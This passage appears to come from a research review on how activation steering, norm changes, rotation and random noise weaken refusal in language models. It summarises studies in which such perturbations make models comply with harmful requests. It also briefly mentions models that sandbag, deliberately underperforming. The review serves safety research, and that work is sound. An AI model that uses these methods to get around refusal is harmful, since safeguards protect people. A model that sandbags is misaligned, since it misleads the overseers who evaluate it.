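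$$\cos\theta' = \frac{\mu\cos\theta}{\mu\sqrt{1+c^2}} = \frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}$$

For an activation that starts with a cosine of 0.30, this gives:

| Relative strength $c$ | New norm | Refusal component after RMSNorm | Cosine with $\hat r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 $\mu$ | 100% | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 $\mu$ | 80% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.41 $\mu$ | 71% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 2.24 $\mu$ | 45% | 0.13 |

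A random vector fits the assumption well. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with any fixed direction is typically about 1/64. Even at $c = 2$, it changes the projection on $\hat r$ by only about 0.03 $\mu$, compared with the original 0.30 $\mu$. A vector taken from the model's own features may overlap with $\hat r$ much more.

Restoring the original norm afterwards doesn't help, because it leaves the cosine reduced. A safeguard that only keeps norms in their usual range wouldn't prevent this kind of dilution.

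The dilution shrinks every other component of the activation by the same factor, so it isn't specific to refusal. Refusal would fail first only if it had less margin than other abilities. If a model needed a cosine of at least 0.20 to refuse, it would barely still refuse at $c = 1$ and would stop refusing at $c = 2$. We can't use the formula to find that threshold or to determine whether a fixed one exists, so we have to measure how random vectors affect compliance.

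### Scaling vectors by the layer's norm

The relative strength $c$ measures a steering vector against the layer's average norm. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) does the same for the refusal direction itself. It divides the difference between the harmful and harmless averages at each layer by that layer's average norm $\mu_l$:

$$\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful},l} - \mu_{\text{harmless},l}}{\mu_l}$$

Measuring the refusal signal relative to the average activation norm can reverse a conclusion about where refusal is strong. If the signal's length grows from 10 to 20 between two layers while the average norm grows from 50 to 200, the signal falls from 20% of the norm to 10%.

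An informal forum experiment used norms to set steering strength. It added a safety direction to chat models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families at every layer between 40 and 90 percent of the way through the network. The length of the vector at layer $l$ was

$$\alpha_l = m\,\frac{\mu_l}{\sqrt d}$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $m$ an adjustable multiplier. Steering towards safety at $m = 1$ raised Qwen's safety score from 89.6 to 97.3 percent, and steering away from it lowered safety in all four models. All four broke down at $m = 3$.

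With 4,096 coordinates and $m = 1$, each addition is only 1.6 percent of the average norm. But the additions accumulate in the residual stream, and over 16 layers they could reach 25 percent of the norm, or 75 percent at $m = 3$. The four models broke down at the same multiplier, which is some evidence that relative strength is a better unit than raw length. The factor $\sqrt d$ has a weaker justification because it comes from the typical cosine between random directions, whereas real activations are not spread evenly across directions.

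Any such calibration also depends on which tokens go into the average. If 99 tokens have a norm of 100 and the first token has a norm of 10,000, the average is 199. A vector scaled to $c = 1$ using that average would have $c \approx 2$ for the other 99 tokens.

### The shared component that sets gate thresholds

Activations in a layer share a component, their average, which researchers often subtract before comparing them. Tuomi presents evidence that models use this component to set the thresholds of their MLP gates. Let $b$ be the average input to an MLP after normalization. For a gate with weights $w$ and a learned bias $b_0$, an input $x$ gives

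$$w \cdot x + b_0 = \underbrace{(w \cdot b + b_0)}_{\text{the same for every token}} + \; w \cdot (x - b)$$

The first term is the gate's resting value. In layer 10 of Phi-2, the median resting value is −1.25, so the part specific to the current token must contribute more than 1.25 to make a typical gate's input positive. Nearly all of the resting value comes from the shared component, and the learned bias supplies only about −0.02.

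Tuomi tested this by changing the size of the shared component at one layer at a time. In layer 10, about 1 percent of gate outputs normally exceed 0.5. Removing the component raised that share by 8.6 percentage points, halving the component raised the share by 2.3 points, and doubling it lowered the share by 0.9 points. Removing the same amount along a random direction raised the share by only 0.15 points.

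Deleting a component also shortens the activation, and normalization then amplifies what remains, which could open gates too. To rule this out, Tuomi moved the shared component to another direction instead of deleting it, which kept the norm about the same. Moving it to a random direction had almost the same effect as deleting it (7.8 points), while moving it to the average direction of layer 18, which has a cosine of 0.94 with that of layer 10, had almost no effect (0.3 points). The gates therefore depend on the direction of the shared component, even when the norm is about the same.

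An unusual prompt can have a similar effect without any editing. When Tuomi gave Phi-2 a single token repeated over and over, the factor that normalization divides by grew 8 to 15 times, and the shared component almost vanished from the MLP's input. A typical gate in layer 24 went from being active on 9 percent of tokens to 79 percent. The normalizing factor returned to its usual size when the prompt repeated a sequence of four tokens instead, so ordinary text is far from this condition.

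Changing the shared component also had an effect in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qwen is more like the models in most refusal studies, since it uses RMSNorm and its gates have no bias. Removing the component in Qwen raised the share of tokens with an active gate by about 30 percentage points. The mechanism seems to be absent in Meta's older OPT models, where a bias in the normalization step cancels the shared component. Tuomi tested moved components only in Phi-2, at one layer.

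This matters for steering because few vectors are exactly perpendicular to the shared component. In Phi-2, that component is 33 to 44 percent as long as an average activation. Suppose it is 40 percent, and a steering vector with $c = 1$ has a cosine of −0.2 with it but is otherwise unrelated to the activation. Adding the vector reduces the shared component to 15 percent of the new norm, compared with 28 percent for a perpendicular vector. A slight overlap can therefore shift thousands of gates at once, whatever concept the vector represents.

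Thresholds of this kind also complicate the dilution argument. Suppose a gate in a model without gate biases gets +3 from the refusal signal and −2 from the shared component. Adding a perpendicular vector with $c = 1$ reduces these to 2.12 and −1.41, and the sum is still positive. Because the threshold shrinks along with the signal, dilution alone can make the gate's output smaller but can't switch the gate off. For that, the added vector itself must push the gate the other way. Tuomi found that removing the shared component changed Phi-2's predictions 50 to 130 times as much as adding random noise of the same relative size.

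The shared component is a form of anisotropy, so refusal could depend on the uneven geometry of activations through gate thresholds. In Phi-2, the shared component is mostly distinct from the massive activations, although Tuomi reports that in other models its largest coordinates are the massive ones. None of these experiments measured refusal. Gates involved in refusal probably have thresholds like other gates, but it is unknown whether shifting those thresholds would make a model refuse less, refuse more or just write nonsense.

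### Refusal as an affine function

A linear function plus a constant is called an affine function. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that refusal needs such a constant. Earlier methods treat the zero vector as the point where refusal is absent, but typical activations are far from zero, and a model's usual level of a behaviour isn't necessarily none. They measure refusal from a reference point instead. With $r$ the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, the degree of refusal in an activation $h$ is

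$$\alpha(h) = \frac{\langle r,\ h - \mu_{\text{harmless}}\rangle}{\|r\|^2}$$

This is 0 at the harmless average and 1 at the harmful one. To set refusal to a chosen level $\alpha$, they remove the activation's component along $r$, put back the component that the harmless average has, and add $\alpha r$:

$$h' = h - \mathrm{proj}_r(h) + \mathrm{proj}_r(\mu_{\text{harmless}}) + \alpha r$$

If activations average (5, 3) on harmful requests and (2, 3) on harmless ones, then $r$ is (3, 0). Directional ablation turns the activation (6, 4) into (0, 4), which has a refusal level of −0.67 on the new scale, well below the harmless average. The affine method with $\alpha = 0$ gives (2, 4), whose first coordinate is typical of harmless requests.

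Marshall and colleagues tested this on ten models, editing all tokens at one layer near the middle. In Llama 3 8B, the setting controlled refusal more consistently than adding $r$, whose effect depends on how much refusal the prompt has already produced. Control was still imperfect, since the model refused harmful and harmless prompts at nearly the same rate only at settings of about −0.5 and 1.5, slightly beyond the two averages. *COSMIC* (2025), a later method for finding refusal directions, also uses affine editing, which generalizes ablation and addition.

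The clearest evidence that the reference point matters comes from a version of RWKV, a recurrent network. Plain ablation, which moved the projection far from its usual values, made the model produce nonsense. When Marshall and colleagues restored the projection to a typical harmless value, the model wrote coherent text and complied with the harmful request they show as an example. This is only one model, though, and Arditi and colleagues found that ablation leaves many transformers coherent.

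The effect of dilution also depends on the reference point. Adding an unrelated vector shrinks cosines towards zero, which could be on either side of the boundary between refusing and answering. The same disturbance could therefore make one model answer harmful requests and another refuse harmless ones. Suppose harmful requests have a cosine of 0.60 with the refusal direction, harmless ones have 0.40, and the boundary is fixed at 0.50. At $c = 0.75$, the cosine for harmful requests falls to 0.48 and the model answers them. If the values are instead −0.40 for harmful requests, −0.60 for harmless ones and −0.50 for the boundary, the cosine for harmless requests rises to −0.48 and the model refuses them.

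Doubling the harmless average from (2, 3) to (4, 6) raises its refusal level from 0 to 0.67, although the next block receives the same input. Refusal levels are therefore comparable only between activations of similar norm. Assuming similar norms seems reasonable for ordinary prompts. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) found that activations from harmful and harmless prompts have similar norms throughout Qwen2.5-7B, which also makes it unlikely that this model uses the norm to signal refusal.

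### Separating norm from angle

Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether activations encode concepts in their norm or their direction. They used seven models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their four datasets covered truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment (two datasets), but not refusal.

For each model and dataset, one linear probe (a simple classifier) was trained on the full activation, a second on the activation rescaled to length 1, and a third on the norm alone. Rescaling changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the first two probes identified the sentiment of short film reviews with 92.5 and 92.4 percent accuracy. The norm-only probe reached 53 percent, and across all models and datasets the norm-only probes scored between 45 and 58 percent, close to chance.

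They also measured how much norms vary. Three quarters of the way through the network, the standard deviation of the last prompt token's norm was 6 to 9 percent of the average in the six Llama and Qwen models, but 53 percent in Gemma 2 9B. A test that accepts norms within two standard deviations of the average would be strict in Llama, but in Gemma it would accept any norm from almost zero to twice the average. Pooling all prompt tokens makes the spread much larger, up to 479 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, largely because the first token's norm is so large.

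To see what the norm does during steering, Aparin and Gaintseva set the angle and the norm separately. Let $s$ be the concept direction and $v$ the direction of whatever remains of activation $x$ after removing its component along $s$. They replace $x$ with

$$y = \beta\,\|x\|\left(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the new cosine with the concept direction, and $\beta$ scales the norm. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of its normal value, averaged over models and datasets.

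| Cosine $\gamma$ | $\beta = 0.9$ | $\beta = 1.0$ | $\beta = 1.1$ | $\beta = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At the highest steering strength, making the activation 20 percent longer than normal cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8. It had little effect on the concept, since scores on the concept tasks varied by at most 2.5 points across the four norms. Keeping the norm exactly normal was therefore not the safest choice under strong steering. But perplexity was still 84 times higher than normal, so the model was badly damaged, and at low strength the extra length brought no benefit.

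Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for other information next to the concept. This is hard to reconcile with RMSNorm, because the proportion between the concept and everything else depends only on $\gamma$, and the next block receives the same input for every $\beta$. Another possible explanation, based on the scaling formula, is that strong steering gives later blocks abnormal inputs, so their outputs are probably abnormal too, and a longer activation reduces the relative effect of those outputs. That would also explain why shortening the activation to 0.9 made perplexity worse.

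Two other comparisons in the study also change only the norm, and they seem to disagree. In the first, the researchers chose an addition for each token that reached the target cosine, then either kept the new norm or restored the old one. If the activation has cosine $k$ with the concept beforehand, such an addition changes its norm by the factor

$$\frac{\|y\|}{\|x\|} = \sqrt{\frac{1-k^2}{1-\gamma^2}}$$

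This is 1.40 for $k = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.7$. Keeping the extra length gave much lower perplexity at high strengths than restoring the norm. In the second comparison, adding the same vector to every token gave nearly the same results with and without restoring the norm.

The first token may account for the difference. In many models its activation has such a large norm that adding a fixed vector barely changes its direction, whereas a method that gives every token the same target cosine rotates it as far as the others. If much of the damage comes from rotating the first token, the norm of ordinary tokens may matter less than the first comparison suggests. Repeating the experiment without changing the first token would show whether it does.

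The rest of the activation matters even when the norm and the concept's cosine are fixed. Aparin and Gaintseva turned the remaining component $v$ by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, a change that a check on norm and one projection would not detect. Perplexity rose by a further 22 to 23 percent on average, and by 32 to 43 percent when they turned $v$ towards directions in which activations vary a lot.

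### Changing refusal by rotation

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, did test refusal. Their method rotates activations within a fixed plane, defined by a refusal direction and the main direction along which refusal directions vary between layers. If $P$ is the plane, $h_P$ the part of the activation within it and $u_\theta$ the unit vector at angle $\theta$ in the plane, the rotated activation is

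$$h' = h - h_P + \|h_P\|\,u_\theta$$

Rotating an activation within a plane preserves its norm, because the part outside the plane doesn't change and the part inside keeps its length. In six models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, rotating the normalized input of every attention and MLP block through a full circle moved the models from refusing harmful requests to answering them and back again. Scores on general tests stayed mostly stable, with Qwen2.5-3B the main exception, so the compliance wasn't simply a result of damaging the models.

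Vu and Nguyen also compared rotation with addition and ablation in the plane spanned by the refusal direction and each individual activation. With strengths tuned for each method, rotation and addition produced identical compliance rates in each of the six models, ranging from 63 to 88 percent under the HarmBench classifier. One would expect this if the angle is what matters, because normalization turns an addition into a rotation.

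Ablation did much worse, with compliance of 39 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and 6 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, no higher than without steering. Part of the reason may be that ablation sets the projection on the refusal direction to zero. In the layers of Qwen2.5-7B that separate harmful from harmless requests well, harmful requests have positive projections and harmless ones have negative projections, so ablation leaves activations between the two groups. The choice of direction may matter too, since Arditi and colleagues found ablation effective in Llama 3 8B with a direction they selected for that purpose.

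The formula for this method preserves the norm, although Dang and Ngo argue that it doesn't and that the resulting distortion makes small models incoherent. For example, an activation whose part in the plane is (3, 4) and whose remainder has length 12 has a norm of 13. Rotating it to angle 0 changes the part in the plane to (5, 0), and the norm is still 13. Dang and Ngo's proof shows that a target angle of 0 generally changes the activation, but not that it changes the norm.

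Their own method produces more stable text, but it differs in two other ways. It rotates every activation by the same amount instead of sending them all to the same angle, so activations that differed within the plane still differ afterwards. It also acts only at layers where the harmful and harmless averages have projections of opposite sign. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the compliance rate was 74 percent with this method and 13 percent with the standard form of Vu and Nguyen's method. Both methods preserve the norm, so the norm can't explain this gap.

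In both studies, the intervention rotated activations without changing their norms, and the models answered harmful requests. A normal norm is therefore not sufficient for refusal. Neither study changed only the norm, so they don't show whether a normal norm is necessary. The rotated activations may still have been out of range in one of the stricter senses.

As a control, Vu and Nguyen rotated activations in a random plane, which had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models. This is weaker evidence that the refusal plane is special than it seems, because a random plane contains very little of an activation. With 4,096 coordinates, the part inside the plane typically has about 2 percent of the activation's norm, so even a half-turn within the plane changes the activation's overall direction by only about 2.5 degrees. Adding a perpendicular vector with $c = 1$ changes it by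 45 degrees, so it is a much harder test of whether refusal withstands an unrelated disturbance.

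## What random and unrelated perturbations do to refusal

Adding random vectors of about this size makes models answer some harmful requests, but they still refuse most of them. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, using chat models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon families with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests. The researchers then added each of 1,000 random directions at one layer, at relative strength $c$, to the tokens of both the request and the reply. In the February 2026 version of the study, moderate steering in a middle layer produced average compliance rates of 4.6 percent in Llama 3.1 8B ($c = 0.75$) and 3.8 percent in Qwen2.5-7B ($c = 0.5$). The other responses, more than 95 percent, counted as safe, but they include any that were incoherent.

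Stronger steering had larger effects. In the first version of the study, Llama 3 8B needed $c = 2$ to reach a compliance rate of 8 percent on a single request for bomb-making instructions. Steering worked best in the middle layers and did much less in late ones. In Falcon3, the compliance rate rose with strength and then fell because the output became incoherent, which the scoring rule counts as safe.

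Qwen3-8B judged whether responses were unsafe. Human annotators checked one flagged response from Llama 3.1 8B for each of the 100 requests and agreed that 94 were unsafe, so at least 94 of the requests drew an unsafe response under some random vector. The annotators checked only flagged responses, so the true rates could be higher if Qwen3-8B missed unsafe ones.

The first version of the study gives a range of 2 to 27 percent for random steering, and the February 2026 version gives 1 to 13 percent. Online summaries still repeat the earlier range. The first version's rates are probably higher partly because it used stronger steering. It tested the full set of requests at $c = 2$ in Llama 3 8B and $c = 1.5$ in Qwen2.5-7B, and found average rates of 17 and 10 percent, respectively. The 27 percent was the rate for one category, hacking requests, in Llama 3 8B.

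Korznikov and colleagues did not steer special tokens, such as the marker that begins the text, because leaving them alone made the output more coherent. In Llama 3.1, this marker is the first token and has a massive activation. It can't attend to later tokens, so steering them left its activation unchanged. Random steering therefore doesn't make Llama comply by damaging that activation.

### How much a random vector overlaps with refusal

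Random vectors are unlikely to affect refusal by happening to point against the refusal direction. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction's cosine with any fixed direction has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.016 in Llama 3.1 8B. Fewer than one random vector in ten billion has a cosine below −0.1.

Overlap with a single refusal direction is too small to explain the result directly. Suppose that $c = 0.75$ and that a harmful request normally gives a projection of 0.30 $\mu$ onto that direction, where $\mu$ is the layer's average activation norm. If overlap alone caused refusal to fail under 4.6 percent of random vectors, those vectors would be the ones whose cosine with the refusal direction is below about −0.026. They lower the projection by at least 0.02 $\mu$, or 7 percent. But any perpendicular vector of the same length reduces the refusal component by 20 percent once RMSNorm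 has rescaled the activation. If a 7 percent drop in the normalized component were enough to stop refusal, nearly every random vector would make the model comply, rather than 4.6 percent of them.

Refusal may involve several directions, which gives a random vector more to overlap with. The part of a random unit vector that lies in a subspace with $k$ dimensions has a typical length of

$$\sqrt{k/d}$$

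If refusal depends on five dimensions, the most that Wollschläger and colleagues found in their refusal cones, a random vector's overlap with them is 0.035. The overlap rises to 0.16 with 100 dimensions and 0.31 with 400. Overlap could therefore matter if refusal depended on hundreds of dimensions, but its effect would then be hard to distinguish from general disruption.

Refusal may well need more than five dimensions. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B, five-dimensional subspaces did not fully capture refusal in general contexts, beyond safety. However, the extra directions seem weaker than the first. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), leaving out the first of five directions made ablation much less effective. Adding the second direction to Qwen3-8B made it refuse some harmless requests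 but soon made its output nonsensical, and adding the fifth never caused refusal.

Korznikov and colleagues also measured overlap with the refusal direction, but for sparse autoencoder features rather than random vectors. Steering Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 of these features produced compliance rates 1 to 4 percentage points higher than steering with random vectors. Of the 1,000 features, 817 broke refusal on at least one of 100 requests. The most effective feature broke refusal on 35 requests and had a cosine similarity of 0.005 with the refusal direction.

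For the seven most effective features, the cosines with this refusal direction range from −0.022 to 0.024, with an average absolute value of 0.013, as expected for random directions. Four are positive and three negative, although only one sign should weaken refusal. Overlap with this direction therefore doesn't explain why these features work. It could still explain part of the effect of other vectors, and the features could overlap with directions that matter in later layers.

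### Steering vectors that do overlap

Vectors for concepts related to a model's character can overlap with refusal much more than random vectors do. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) examined nine such vectors, including ones for sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and coordination with other AI systems. They computed each vector as the difference in mean activations between multiple-choice answers that show the trait and answers that lack it. In six models, they then added the vector to the activations, multiplied by factors between −1.5 and 1.5, and measured compliance on JailbreakBench.

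On plain requests, steering typically changed the compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points. Changes often exceeded 30 points when the prompt also tried to get around refusal, for example by asking the model to begin with a compliant sentence (prefix injection). The openness and sycophancy vectors generally increased compliance, while the vector for coordinating with other AI systems reduced it, so a vector's apparent meaning was a poor predictor of its effect.

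The cosine with the refusal direction was a much better guide. For each vector, Li and colleagues measured how quickly compliance rises with the steering multiplier:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{compliance}(1.5) - \text{compliance}(-1.5)}{3}$$

They then regressed this slope on the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction. Under prefix injection, the cosine similarity explained at least 85 percent of the variance in five of the six models. To test whether this overlap causes the effect, they removed each steering vector's component along the refusal direction before adding the vector. The last column of the table shows how much this reduced the average change in compliance over all three kinds of prompt.

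| Model | Variance explained, plain requests | Variance explained, prefix injection | Reduction after removing the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 90% | 87% | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 85% | 87% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66% | 2% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 85% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 91% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84% | 88% | 19% |

The exception, Qwen2.5-3B, is probably not very informative. Under prefix injection, steering changed its compliance by only 1.4 points on average, so there was little variance to explain. Each regression also has only nine data points, and the nine vectors come from questions in the same format.

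In the last two columns, overlap with the refusal direction explains 85 percent of the variance, but removing it eliminates only about a fifth of the effect. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal also depends on other directions, and that later layers may recreate the component they removed. The two numbers also measure different things. Suppose each vector's component along the refusal direction comes with a component four times as large along some other direction, and both have the same effect per unit. The cosine with the refusal direction would then predict the total effect almost perfectly, but removing the component along the refusal direction would eliminate only a fifth of it. The refusal direction may partly be a marker for something broader that these vectors share, such as a tendency to go along with the user.

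The slope also misses any effect that is the same whether a vector is added or subtracted. If a vector raises compliance by 10 points either way, the slope is zero. Dilution by normalization is such an effect when the vector is perpendicular to the activation, because adding and subtracting it lengthen the activation by the same amount. The high correlations are therefore good evidence that overlap matters for the difference between adding and subtracting a vector, but they can't rule out dilution. Li and colleagues report that negative steering roughly reversed the effects of positive steering, so dilution was probably not the main effect at the strengths they used.

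General damage doesn't seem to explain their results either. In Qwen2.5-14B, scores on two knowledge tests changed by at most 3.2 points. The researchers left incomprehensible responses out of the compliance rate instead of counting them as safe. A vector aligned with the refusal direction sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, and one opposed to it reduced them. This is what one would expect if the vectors act on refusal itself.

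The regression also gives an idea of how much effect overlap would have for a random vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 coordinates, the typical cosine is 0.017. On plain requests, that corresponds to a change of about half a percentage point, up or down, for each unit of the multiplier. Comparing this with the 3.8 percent in Korznikov and colleagues suggests that random vectors work mostly through something other than overlap, though the comparison is rough because Li and colleagues don't scale their vectors to the layer's norm.

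### Vectors for formatting and for less over-refusal

Developers may steer a model for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built a vector that makes models write in JSON, a structured data format. This vector raised Llama 2 7B's compliance with 400 plain harmful requests from 0 to 11.5 percent. A second vector, built from compliant and refusing replies to harmless instructions, raised compliance in Llama 3 8B from 2 to 38.5 percent. Overlap with a refusal direction easily explains the second result, because the vector is essentially such a direction with its sign reversed.

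The JSON vector is more interesting for the question of usual ranges. Instead of adding a fixed amount, Xiong and colleagues set each activation's projection on the JSON direction to the average for prompts that ask for JSON. If $u$ is the unit vector for that direction and $\bar z$ the average projection, the new activation is

$$h' = h + (\bar z - \langle h, u\rangle)\,u$$

The projection is therefore typical of ordinary prompts, at least along this one direction, yet refusal still weakens. This may be because a reply that starts with an opening brace can't also start with "I'm sorry". In line with this, steering changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of the reply, especially on harmful requests.

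Xiong and colleagues also argue that steering makes the model represent harmful requests as harmless. In a two-dimensional map of activations at layer 30, JSON steering moved 58 percent of harmful requests to the harmless side of a boundary, and compliance steering moved 61 percent. This is weak evidence. They made the map with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together but distorts larger distances, so a boundary in the map may not match anything the model uses. The two vectors also moved similar shares of requests across the boundary, although compliance steering generally weakened refusal more. A random vector of the same length might have moved as many.

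Refusal can also weaken in ways that a test with plain requests would miss. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models with up to 8 billion parameters to reduce over-refusal. The models largely kept refusing plain harmful requests but became much more likely to comply when a jailbreak preceded the request. This happened even with a method that makes the steering vector perpendicular to a direction for justified refusal. Li and colleagues likewise found larger effects under prefix injection. A plausible explanation is that plain harmful requests are far from the point where the model would answer, and jailbreaks bring them close enough for a small disturbance to make it comply. The low compliance rates under random steering come from plain requests, so they may understate how much closer random vectors bring the model to complying.

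### Noise scaled to each activation

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, report much larger effects of random noise. They left the request alone and added noise only from the point where the reply begins, before each new token. They rescaled the noise $\delta$ to have the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, taken over coordinates, as the activation $h$:

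$$\delta' = \mu(h) + \frac{\delta - \mu(\delta)}{\sigma(\delta)}\,\sigma(h)$$

These perturbations are as large as the activations, although Gu and colleagues describe them as small. The squared norm of any vector with $d$ coordinates is $d(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$, so $\delta'$ has exactly the same norm as $h$, and the relative strength is $c = 1$ for every token. If the coordinates average close to zero, the noise turns the activation by about 45 degrees.

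Matching the norm also doesn't keep individual coordinates in range. Suppose an activation has 4,095 coordinates with a typical size of 0.2 and one outlier of 20. The standard deviation over all coordinates is about 0.37, and the noise has this size in every coordinate, so it is nearly twice as large as the ordinary values but barely changes the outlier. Anisotropy can therefore make refusal more fragile under noise scaled to the norm, even if refusal doesn't use the outlier. It can have the same effect with the random vectors in Korznikov and colleagues, whose length also depends on the norm.

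Gu and colleagues tested 12 models on 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset, adding noise at one layer at a time. Noise at the most effective layer led to unsafe replies in 45 percent of cases in Qwen2.5-7B and 41 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. Noise in at least one layer led to an unsafe reply for 89 percent of requests in Qwen and 96 percent in Llama.

The any-layer figures are easy to misread because each request gets as many attempts as the model has layers, and the automatic judge agreed with human labels only 79 percent of the time. If the judge wrongly flagged 5 percent of safe replies, and its errors were independent, the model would appear to comply with 81 percent of requests in at least one of 32 layers even if it never did. The single-layer figures are more reliable, although choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates them too. They also depend on the noise.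 In Llama 3.1 8B, the best-layer rate was 42, 56 and 65 percent with three random seeds.

This is still far above the 4 to 5 percent in Korznikov and colleagues. The noise was stronger, the judge was less accurate, and the replies were short, so the judge may have counted a compliant opening as unsafe when a longer reply might have corrected it. The experiments differ in too many ways to say how much each difference contributes.

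The results with unscaled noise show why the noise's strength relative to the activations matters. Without rescaling, the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B's steered replies rose from about 700 to more than 600,000, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell slightly. Standard Gaussian noise in 4,096 dimensions has a norm of about 64. If Llama 3.1's ordinary coordinates have a size of about 0.2, as in the middle layers of Llama 2, its activations have a norm of about 13, and the unscaled noise is about five times as large ($c = 5$). Larger activations in Qwen would explain why the noise affected it less. Llama's perplexities are odd, though, because even its unsteered replies have a perplexity of 886, which is far too high for text that a model has just written itself.

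Gu and colleagues also compared random noise with perturbations of the same length whose direction they computed from the model's gradients. Using the computed directions raised the best-layer rate from 45 to 74 percent in Qwen and from 41 to 82 percent in Llama, so direction makes a large difference when strength is fixed.

### Training models to refuse under noise

If noise breaks refusal because the model never saw noisy activations in training, training it on them should help. Gu and colleagues trained models to give their original safe replies while adding noise to the layers where it had done the most damage. They trained for only 20 steps, then averaged the new weights with the old ones to preserve general ability.

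On held-out cases, the best-layer rate fell from 60 to 28 percent in Llama 3.2 3B and from 36 to 13 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 35 to 30 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. The drop in Llama 3.1 8B may have been smaller partly because its final weights included just 10 percent of the trained version, compared with 50 percent in the other two. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 1 to 4 points.

The held-out cases come from the same 100 requests as the training cases, so some of the improvement could be specific to those requests. Results on HEx-PHI, a different set of harmful requests, are better evidence. There, the rate of unsafe replies fell from 63 to 16 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 37 to 33 percent in Llama 3.1 8B.

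Where this training works, the model still refuses when noise has rotated its activations by about 45 degrees. This is evidence that refusal does not strictly require activations to stay within their usual range. The dependence seems to come at least partly from what the model saw in training, and a modest amount of extra training can reduce it.

### Overlap, dilution or disrupted harm detection

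There are three main explanations for why an added vector weakens refusal. The vector may point against the refusal direction (overlap). It may lengthen the activation, so that normalization shrinks the refusal component (dilution). Or it may disturb the computation by which the model recognizes a request as harmful, so that it never produces a strong refusal signal. They make different predictions:

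| Test | Overlap | Dilution | Disrupted harm detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying many random vectors of equal length | Very small differences between vectors | The same requests fail with every vector | Different requests fail with different vectors |
| Reversing the vector's sign | The effect reverses | The effect stays the same | No fixed relation |
| Adding the vector only after the request | Refusal can fail | Refusal can fail | Refusal survives |

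The results of Li and colleagues fit the overlap explanation best. The cosine predicts which vectors weaken refusal, reversing a vector roughly reverses its effect, and removing the overlap reduces the effect. But most of the effect remains after the overlap is removed, so overlap with one direction only partly explains the effect, even for these vectors.

For random vectors, pure dilution fails the first test. At the same strength, some vectors broke refusal of the single bomb-making request and others did not. In Llama 3.1 8B, 387 of the 1,000 random vectors broke refusal on at least five requests, and in Qwen2.5-7B 313 did. If only length mattered, either all of the vectors would reach five or none would. Vectors that broke refusal in one category of harm were also only slightly more likely to break it in another. This counts against overlap too, because a vector that opposes a common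 refusal direction should weaken refusal in every category.

Dilution could still contribute by bringing a request closer to the point where the model complies, and other effects of the vector could then determine whether it does. Dilution would also fit the weak effect in late layers. Just before the output, shrinking every component by the same factor makes the model less certain but doesn't change which token is most likely, and Korznikov and colleagues always chose the most likely token. Disruption also fits the layer pattern, because a vector added in a late layer comes after most of the computation.

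A vector's effect on refusal depends on the request it is paired with, which fits some form of disruption best. Korznikov and colleagues similarly attribute the effects of autoencoder features to interference with nonlinear circuits. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) say jailbreak prompts have a related effect, pushing activations past a boundary where models become less sensitive to harm.

It is less clear that these perturbations break harm detection. When Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with a feature for "brand identity", the model sometimes began with a disclaimer and then complied. In one case, it said that it would not actually write a scam email and then wrote one. The disclaimers suggest that the model had recognized the problem with the request. Gu and colleagues added noise only after the request, so the model had already processed the request normally, but refusal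 still failed. Noise can therefore break the later steps that turn a recognized harm into a refusal or keep the refusal going.

Refusal may also be more fragile than the abilities it holds back. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) added noise to the weights of models that deliberately perform below their ability, which exposed what the models could do. The noise seems to damage the models' tendency to hold back before it damages the underlying ability. Refusal might respond similarly, but they did not study refusal, and they disturbed weights instead of activations. In Kaya's experiments on refusal, random errors in the weights had almost no effect on average compliance, although those errors were only as large as the rounding error of 4-bit quantization.

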